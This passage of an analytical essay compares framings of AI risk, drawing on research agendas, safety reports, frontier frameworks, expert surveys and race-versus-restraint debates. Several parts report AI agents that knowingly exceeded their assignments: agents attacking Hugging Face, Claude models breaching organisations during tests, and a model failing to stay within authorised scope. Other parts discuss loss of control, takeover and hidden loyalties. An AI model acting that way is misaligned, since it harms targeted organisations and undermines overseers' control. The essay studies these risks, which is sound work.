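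### Have commercial incentives supplied alignment?

Critch said he would change his mind and send more new researchers into alignment if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. The companies have kept trying. They train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method that grew out of a 2017 paper Christiano co-wrote. Critch had listed that paper as an example of preference learning.

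Christiano, however, was concerned that companies would try and fail, and in 2026 developers reported several failures. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their assignment. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

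The shelved release fits Critch's idea of a threshold quite well, because OpenAI held back a product that was not reliable enough. The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because a release threshold does not prevent harm during testing. Commercial pressure may therefore do less to make AI safe inside the company that develops it. Customers may also be more likely to notice an unfinished task than an agent that exceeded its permissions to finish one.

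Companies have therefore made the effort Critch expected, but their results have not yet made outside alignment research unnecessary. The British government pays for such research, so it evidently thinks there is more to do. But outsiders may not succeed where companies with far larger budgets have failed.

Critch expected all ten areas to become less neglected between 2020 and 2030, but these forecasts are harder to check. He defined neglect as a shortage of technical progress compared with what is needed, so a popular subject can still be neglected. More capable models may need better safety methods, so an area could become more neglected even while researchers make progress.

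Critch's forecast for agent foundations looks reasonable. In 2020 he thought that about half the world's progress in this area came from MIRI, which has since turned towards policy. His forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all looks too optimistic. The field's cooperation methods had not carried over to language models when Hammond and colleagues wrote their report, and funders still saw a need for such work in 2026. Companies could still make the forecast partly right by getting better at training agents to work together, even if they learned little about making groups of agents safe.

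Companies use preference learning widely, as Critch expected, but a neglect score of zero would mean that the field had made all the progress it needed. Agents that knowingly exceed their instructions are evidence that it hasn't, though weaker evidence if the remedy is tighter security rather than a better way to teach models what people want.

### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could test part of the dispute with agents that share a limited resource, such as a simulated fishery. They could give each agent a different owner and compare models that serve their owners more and less faithfully, without training any of them to cooperate. If the more faithful agents warned their owners about overfishing and helped them agree on limits, the result would favour Christiano's view. If every agent did well on ordinary tests of how it serves its owner but the fish still died out, the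 result would favour Critch's. The test would have to let owners change their instructions as it ran, because Christiano's argument depends on people acting on good advice.

Developers' incident records could help settle the question about commercial incentives. If new models exceeded their authority steadily less often, both inside companies and in products, without laws requiring it, Critch would have a stronger case for sending new researchers elsewhere. If such incidents remained common despite heavy spending to prevent them, the case for recruiting alignment researchers would be stronger, as long as outsiders had ideas that the companies had missed. Neither result would show whether well-aligned systems with different owners could avoid conflict with each other.

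Real negotiations would be better evidence on that point. They would support Christiano's view if rival companies or governments used AI advisers to make an agreement they had previously failed to reach. They would support Critch's view if the advisers correctly predicted the dangers of a race and the leaders believed them, but nobody slowed down.

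## Which framings do research agendas, safety policies and experts follow?

Critch's scores for ten research areas were one person's judgements. Research agendas, safety policies and expert surveys show what larger groups prioritise, but a document may leave out a danger because its writers consider it unimportant or because they agreed to write about something else. Scant coverage of a subject is most informative when the subject falls within the document's stated scope.

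### Research agendas and official reports

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting agenda. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the agenda is good evidence of what competitors can agree on.

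The research agenda has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and check the result. Control covers how to monitor a system after deployment and intervene if it misbehaves. Most of the topics concern one system at a time, such as how to find loopholes in its training objective, understand its internal workings or keep it from resisting shutdown.

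Song and colleagues exclude AI policy research from their agenda, which is why it contains no work on treaties, liability or competition law. They stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, and they still cite structural concerns as reasons to do particular technical work. For example, mechanisms inside chips might help show whether a country is complying with an international agreement. They also identify research that rivals would benefit from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

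Song and colleagues expect failures among interacting agents to become increasingly prominent. They note, for example, that a car that drives safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. But they discuss such failures mainly as a form of robustness testing, next to attacks by malicious users, and give them no section of their own, while the assessment of loss-of-control risk has one. The remit does not explain this choice, because failures among agents are a technical subject. Framing probably contributed to it, and the state of the research may have too. These failures often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, which leaves fewer established methods to list.

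The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is meant to summarise evidence for governments without recommending policies. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They give 26 pages to malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), 13 to malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and 12 to systemic risks (labour markets and human autonomy).

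The first two categories closely resemble misuse and accident, the pair that Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered too narrow. The risk chapter has no heading for races between developers, concentration of power or interacting agents. But headings are an imperfect guide, since an Indian minister mentions concentration of power in a foreword as one of the impacts that the report reviews. Page counts are also imperfect, because a subject with more evidence takes more pages to summarise.

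The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026 the writers narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel. These omissions reflect a division of labour, but the new remit still suits some framings better than others. Whatever its writers believe, a report on the frontier will miss part of the harm that the general-purpose-technology framing expects from ordinary AI systems.

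### Rules for developers

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

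The Safety Report and the AI Act use "systemic" differently. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use the word for effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The AI Act uses it for risks that come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely. That includes a chatbot helping a terrorist make a pathogen, whereas Bengio and colleagues count help with weapons as malicious use. Counting mentions of systemic risk in official documents would therefore overestimate support for the structural framing.

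The code's short list largely follows from its legal purpose. A regulator can require a company to test whether a model is good at cyberattacks, but the company could hardly test the model for its effect on wages ten years later.

Companies also list risks in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage those risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind set one for harmful manipulation. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the lists can change within a year.

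The thresholds for AI research match the first step towards a decisive strategic advantage. Those for weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern misuse, which is compatible with any of the four framings. Both kinds of threshold depend on what a model can do, which a test of one agent can underestimate, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. A model might stay below a threshold when a company tests one copy, even though a thousand copies together would cross it. Companies could not easily excuse this gap as outside their remit, because a developer can easily run and test many copies of its own model, whereas it has little control over the labour market.

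In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI thereby acknowledged the competitive incentive at the centre of the structural framing, but treated it as a reason for flexibility rather than a danger to measure and reduce.

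### What researchers publish

Official documents state priorities, but published papers are better evidence of what researchers have worked on. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so the researchers assembled the 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individuals to an earlier collection.

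Self-improving AI agents, collusion between agents and most methods for understanding a model's internal mechanisms appear only or almost only in safety papers. Ethics papers discuss discrimination, working conditions and the environment much more than safety papers do. Research that suits the general-purpose-technology framing therefore looks scarcer in a count of safety papers alone than in a count of safety and ethics papers together.

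Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked a language model to score each safety and ethics paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields. They counted a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both, and 95.4% of papers did. Of the other 163, 72 combined some concerns of both fields without discussing their disagreements, 59 combined concerns and discussed the disagreements, and 32 challenged the other field without trying to combine anything. This last group included 1.5% of ethics papers, more than four times the share of safety papers.

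The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. They revised their own judgements where they found the model's reasons persuasive, so their final agreement with it was not independent. A bigger problem is that the 95.4% does not establish disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. A low score shows only a lack of discussion. Someone who studies how a neural network represents negation has no particular reason to mention workplace surveillance, so ordinary specialisation could account for most of the figure.

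Counts by topic are rougher because one of the two researchers assigned the topics from titles and abstracts, and the team did not compare them with an independent judgement. Among the disengaged papers, about 30% dealt with fairness and inclusive design, 20% with robustness against errors and attacks, and 10% with reward models and related ways to teach systems what people want.

The counts most relevant to the ecological and structural framings cover only the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Six of these papers discussed whether many AI systems can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, and about one in seven discussed race incentives. The papers on race incentives largely agreed that competition undermines precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether developers and states could make credible, enforceable agreements. A paper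 on collusion that ignored AI ethics would not be among the 163, so six is not the total number of papers on interacting agents.

The collection also leaves out posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Critch's production web and Christiano's account of slow failure were both forum posts, so a count of papers misses some of the most influential work on the structural and ecological framings.

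The number of papers on a topic does not show how much money it receives, since a training experiment on a large model may cost far more than a theoretical paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding by topic. Britain's alignment fund is several times the size of the 2026 fund for multi-agent safety, but two funds are too few to show how the field divides its money. A proper count would also need to include what developers spend on their own safety research.

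### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. More than two thirds of those who gave an employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and nine worked for frontier AI companies.

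The experts considered 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. The list includes risks that fit each of the four framings, such as misaligned AI, competitive dynamics (a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems), power centralisation, multi-agent risks, and inequality and unemployment. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

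Each expert rated only risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific mitigations, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for six of the risks.

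| Risk | Experts in this area | Without new mitigations | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These are probabilities of catastrophic harm, which the researchers defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something they considered comparable in one of eight other areas, such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. They should not be read as probabilities of human extinction. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, it would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were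 flourishing. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

The estimates depend heavily on the definition. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The choice of forecasters may also explain part of the gap, since earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than other experts.

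A reader also cannot add the risks together. Without new mitigations, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of these 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they could only happen together. The experts did not estimate the combined probability, and some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

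The table is weak evidence that experts favour one framing. Different groups rated the different risks, and the 95% intervals overlap (16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0–21.6% for competitive dynamics). Average severity was also about 3.49 out of 5 for both. When all 272 experts could choose up to three main concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%.

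The expected effect of mitigations is more informative. Mitigations would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by nearly three fifths but the risk from power centralisation by only about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that a higher risk has more room to fall, but that cannot explain this difference, because the risk from power centralisation started higher and would fall less.

The experts' comments suggest a reason. One thought companies could easily calm the race between them, for example through a jointly owned insurer that policed its members, but was less sure about races between countries. Another thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If both are right, some structural risks are much easier to reduce than others, and a funder learns little from the label "structural" about how easy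 a risk is to reduce. But the study did not specify which mitigations to assume, so the two groups may have imagined different policies.

The last round ended eight months before the Hugging Face attack, so the ratings of multi-agent risks do not take it into account.

### Who experts think should act

The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored as high for most of them. People who use AI or live with its effects mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

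Six of the 24 risks are socioeconomic or environmental, including competitive dynamics, power centralisation and inequality. If developers scored highly for nearly all 24, the experts must hold them responsible for at least some risks that arise from incentives and institutions. This complicates the claim that a structural view moves attention away from developers.

Part of the claim still holds, because the experts rated developers as a group. In the hypothetical race between two developers, the danger barely fell when only one was cautious. Someone can hold both companies responsible and still expect little to change until a rule binds them both. A researcher with this view would still focus on developers, but would study what could make them all act together rather than try to improve one developer's judgement.

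The ratings also combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Developers contribute most directly to a race, for example, but a government may be better able to end it. A single score cannot show which question the experts had in mind.

Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards inside a model cannot resolve risks such as power centralisation, which are more a matter for competition policy, labour protection and government than for developers' safety teams. They also warn that developers and governments could fail together, because competition discourages companies from taking precautions and gives them a reason to press for weaker regulation.

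Some experts disagreed about who should help workers replaced by AI. One compared chatbot developers with solar cell makers, who have no duty to look after coal miners. On this view, retraining call centre staff replaced by chatbots is the call centre's responsibility rather than the developer's. This is close to the general-purpose-technology framing, in which adopters make many of the important decisions. Better data on jobs would not settle the dispute, because it is partly about what people owe one another.

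### Whether framings cause priorities

Framings and priorities may be correlated without one causing the other. A person might study alignment because they fear a single superintelligence. Or they might have trained in machine learning, taken a job on an alignment team and gradually adopted their colleagues' view of the danger. In the second case, the training and the job explain both the framing and the research.

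Experts in the Delphi study rated risks in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may have been especially worried about those risks. Some may have entered a field because they were worried, and others may have become worried through their work. The study cannot separate these explanations. However, experts on a risk are not always more worried about it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns of the whole panel but only 20th in severity among those who knew the subject.

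One expert described how an ecological framing directly affected their estimate of risk. They expected many narrow systems with separate goals to appear within five years, not a single superintelligence, and therefore predicted a range of smaller harms. Someone who expected a single superintelligence might instead predict either safety or catastrophe. The comment does not show that the expert chose different research as a result.

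Studies of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics leave the same question open. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers engaging with the other field's positions often argued about framing itself, such as how much weight to give future catastrophes. But they suggest that the main causes of hostility between the fields may be funding, lobbying and geopolitics, factors they did not study. They also ask whether some of the tension comes from the different disciplines each field draws on.

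Survey experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but they study the public. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

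A framing can therefore raise one worry without displacing another. However, the participants did not have to divide a limited budget between their worries, as research institutions do. A university with only one vacant post cannot hire both a specialist in loss of control and a labour economist, even if the hiring committee cares about both subjects.

Organisations also choose their work based on what they think will succeed. MIRI moved from alignment research to policy although it still feared superintelligence, and Google DeepMind built its safety strategy around risks that its methods could address rather than the category of risk it considered largest.

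None of these studies tests whether a framing changes researchers' own choices. A funder could test the effect on its grant reviewers by randomly assigning them one of two introductions to AI risk, one about a single system that escapes control and one about interacting agents, and asking them all to score the same applications. If the first group favoured alignment projects and the second favoured projects on competition, the framing would have caused the difference. The test would reveal only short-term effects on reviewers. To learn whether framings shape careers, someone would have to ask students how they picture the danger before they choose a research topic, then follow them for several years.

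## Where the framings recommend opposite measures

A research funder can support people with different framings, but a government cannot speed up AI development and slow it down at the same time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise works in such cases, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. For example, if a government lets only a few companies build powerful models, a superintelligence may be easier to contain, but those companies also gain more power over everyone else.

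### Race or restraint

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, opposes a race but sets out the case for one. The case rests on the assumptions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. A person who accepts all this and trusts their own government seems obliged to hurry. Some American officials reason this way. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

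Supporters of a race add that slower AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and hope to use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous to build or release, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Treaties and laws take time as well, and better AI speeds them up only a little.

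The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the world. A country might overpower its rivals if its AI were many generations ahead, but not if it were only one generation ahead. Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Observers in 2025 generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

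The paper sums up its argument in four payoff tables for two countries. The rows below show how one country's payoffs change as the argument proceeds. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Step of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
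| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a country does best by racing, whatever its rival does. The paper concludes from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is a weak result. Racing is still as good as holding back against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. The argument therefore depends on the last row, where both countries gain more from cooperation than either could gain by racing alone. With those numbers, a country does best by holding back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race.

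The paper sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival. If extinction were bad enough to put the payoff for a mutual race below 0, a country would do best to hold back even if it were certain its rival would race. People who rank domination and extinction differently can therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agree about every probability.

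For everyone else, much depends on whether China is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment shows that it is. A later article by Ó hÉigeartaigh, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that governments were investing little in frontier systems. It also argues that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies still published many of their best models, both of which would be unlikely in a real race.

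Some of those who promote the race story profit from it. According to The Wire China, AI companies use it to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign that includes newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. The profit motive is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't make the story false. Public evidence from 2025 cannot rule out a secret Chinese project or a later change of policy.

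In the structural framing, the belief that countries are in an AI race is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if this belief takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Evidence of the belief's effect on American law is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But a state can pass many laws on particular uses of AI without slowing frontier developers.

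Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race by cutting corners on the safe use of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. This argument applies better to a faulty medical program than to a system that escapes human control, because the damage from an escaped system could spread to other countries.

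In 2026, people inside the industry began to propose ways to slow down together. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Three proposals from November show how differently a limit could work:

- **A waiting period.** Amodei wants the law to keep each new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his plan. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.
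- **A limit on capability.** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed thresholds that no company would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the thresholds could depend partly on how well a model predicts text, but that he did not say where to set them.
- **A limit on computing power.** Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors check how companies use their computers, and would cap the share spent on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

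The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. If each generation of models helps build the next, and three-month training runs limit a company to four generations a year, a 14-day wait would reduce this to about three and a half and a 90-day wait to two. The effect would be smaller if older models could do most of the research during the wait.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei wants a law because one company's restraint did not stop its competitors.

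*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American law would slow China down even though it would not bind China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The slowdown would depend on how much of their progress comes from copying, and a Chinese programme that relied on its own research would catch up.

The conflict between racing and restraint is mostly about timing. Many people who want their country to race would accept a slowdown if they could confirm that their rivals were slowing down too, and many who want restraint would not trust an unverified promise. They disagree about whether to slow down before anyone can check. People who want their own country to dominate the world oppose a slowdown on principle, and no inspection would satisfy them.

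Verification research would serve both sides, especially ways to confirm how much computing power a developer uses for training. Better security against model theft would also help both, since it protects a leader's advantage and keeps thieves from continuing the work of a company that has paused.

### Restricting access or building resilience

People who fear that anyone with powerful AI might lose control of it or use it as a weapon want few actors to have it. Governments could limit the number through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open models, which are known as nonproliferation policies. Governments could then watch a handful of companies closely, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

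Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions, which they argue cannot last. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are public. Advanced chips are a possible bottleneck, but as algorithms improve, developers need fewer of them for the same result. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller data centres, and might end up licensing research or restricting where researchers can travel.

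Restrictions inside the model have a different weakness, which is that the model often lacks the information to determine what its output will be used for. An attacker might ask it to summarise someone's public posts and then write a persuasive email, but marketing staff make the same requests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training.

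They also argue that restrictions can weaken defenders. Software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do. If the available models refuse to look for flaws, a hospital's security team loses a useful tool, while a hostile state can train its own. And if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines that ran Windows.

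Access also affects the balance of power between countries. According to oiip's *The Great AI Game*, open models are the main way second-tier states keep access to near-frontier AI. Banning open models would make those states depend on a few foreign companies, even if it kept some criminals from using the models.

The best objection to the case for resilience is that defence does not always catch up. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, so more capable AI on both sides would favour the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help against any bioweapon, whether or not its maker used AI, but an attacker might need only one supplier that does not screen.

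Recent evidence on biological risk has strengthened the critics' case. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which people planned a biological attack on paper. Plans made with a language model and the internet were not significantly more workable than plans made with the internet alone. By 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported evidence that newer models gave more help. A plan is still far from a weapon, but the change suggests that a defence adequate for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

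Even a short delay before a model's general release can be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose hospitals need a year to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have a year to exploit those flaws. If hospitals get it four months early, attackers have eight months. But if hospitals get no early access and do nothing during the delay, attackers still have a year, but it starts later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions may help in the short run and think that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to relying on restrictions as the main defence.

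The conflict over cyberattacks is largely about timing, and both sides can support giving defenders a model first. The conflict over open models is partly about principle. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks that one released model might kill everyone will not accept this rule, because waiting for agreement could be fatal.

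Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. Those three include measures such as protecting democratic institutions, building expertise in government, protecting whistleblowers and setting up early-warning systems. The fourth group includes open models and more competition, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can change its competition policy much more easily than it can withdraw a model that millions of people have copied, so open releases deserve more caution than the rest of the group.

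A person can also support some of these defences for the opposite reason. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that the unusual power of AI makes it even more important for the West not to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Research on defence would serve people on both sides. Useful projects include software that repairs flaws as well as finding them, better DNA screening, and studies of how criminals actually use AI. Researchers could also measure whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more in each field. A government could then restrict a model's help with pathogens while making its help with software security widely available.

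### One controlled project or many competing ones

A single AI project could take as long as it needed over safety, because it would have no competitor to beat. Barnett and Scher think a US national project would centralise control over safeguards and leave fewer organisations holding models that terrorists might steal. However, merging the American companies would end only the race among them, and Barnett and Scher expect the merged project to start an arms race with other countries. To end the race everywhere, the project would have to include rival states or defeat them.

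An example with invented numbers shows when merging AI companies would reduce risk. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 23%. If the companies merge and the single project has a 5% chance of an accident, the merger reduces the total risk unless it creates more than about an 18% chance that someone uses the project to seize power. But if all five companies use the same flawed methods and would fail together, the chance of an accident was only 5% to begin with. The merger would then make a seizure of power more likely without making an accident less likely.

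Narayanan and Kapoor would spread control more widely, through competition between developers and several regulators instead of one, because they worry most about people who use AI for their own ends. Barnett and Scher answer that a world of lightly regulated private companies is unlikely to last, since governments will want control once AI matters enough to armies and economies. If so, people who prefer many projects still need to decide how to limit the governments that step in.

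Even a regulator that owns no AI could hold too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and contains nothing to keep officials honest. He also thought that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves, according to Freedom Bunker. His criticism applies less strongly to a regulator than to a national project, because an official who can only stop a model cannot use it to run an army. But if officials can grant exemptions, they could stop every company except a favoured one, which would then have the same monopoly as a national project.

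Some proposals keep the companies separate but let outsiders see more of what they do. Amodei wants independent experts to work inside each developer with the same access as employees. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories in November, along with powers to order emergency shutdowns. Monitors from several institutions could warn one another about a dangerous model without any of them controlling it. But the pressure to race would remain unless someone could act on their warnings at every company.

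The conflict over whether to centralize AI development is mainly one of principle, because people disagree about whom they would trust with unchecked power, and a mistake could be permanent. Competing companies can still merge later, but if one project has no rivals, there may be nobody left who can make it share power. Timing also matters, because any checks on a central project have to exist before it becomes strong enough to refuse them.

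Both sides would benefit from technical means to divide control, such as a system that requires several independent institutions to consent before anyone can run or alter a powerful model. They would also benefit from better tests for hidden loyalties, since a disloyal model is dangerous whether it belongs to a government or to one of ten companies. Barnett and Scher also ask how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. Every private developer should be able to answer the same question about its own strategy.

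### More obedient systems

Alignment research is meant to prevent AI systems from taking power, but it could also help people use those systems to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing one of these risks often increases the other. A highly capable system with its own goals has reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. If researchers make the system follow its operator instead, the operator can carry out long, complicated plans that an unreliable system would have ruined, and these might include plans to subjugate everyone else.

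Existing techniques show how the framings can recommend opposite measures. Developers train models on ratings of their answers to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. In constitutional AI, a model supplies the ratings instead of people. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this method could also make harmful systems easier to train. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of a model's internal activity associated with a trait such as honesty and strengthen them, but the same method can make a model less honest.

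The danger depends on who has access to the model. An ordinary user can try to trick the finished model into ignoring its training. A developer can go further and replace its aims, and a small amount of extra training can undo earlier safety training. A dictator or a corrupt executive who controls the developers could order them to do this.

It also matters whether a system's aims can change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if the system shares its operator's present goals, and dynamic if it continues to share them as they change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a plotter, who can redirect the system at any time. A statically aligned system may become misaligned when people change their minds. Safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or repurpose them, which creates a similar difficulty because whoever corrects them may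 have bad intentions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that the trade-off has limits. An AI system aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would not help a few people dominate the rest, though developers would have to agree on what those interests are and keep anyone from retraining the system. A capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might also refuse to help. But partial success could combine both dangers if a system obeys well enough to carry out a coup and resists misuse too weakly to refuse one.

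Their evidence comes from a few techniques that developers use on today's language models, and they call their conclusion speculative. Their argument does not imply that researchers should stop working on alignment. If misaligned AI would probably take over, reducing that risk could be worth some increase in the risk of misuse. The argument better supports choosing carefully among alignment projects and putting checks on operators before systems become highly obedient.

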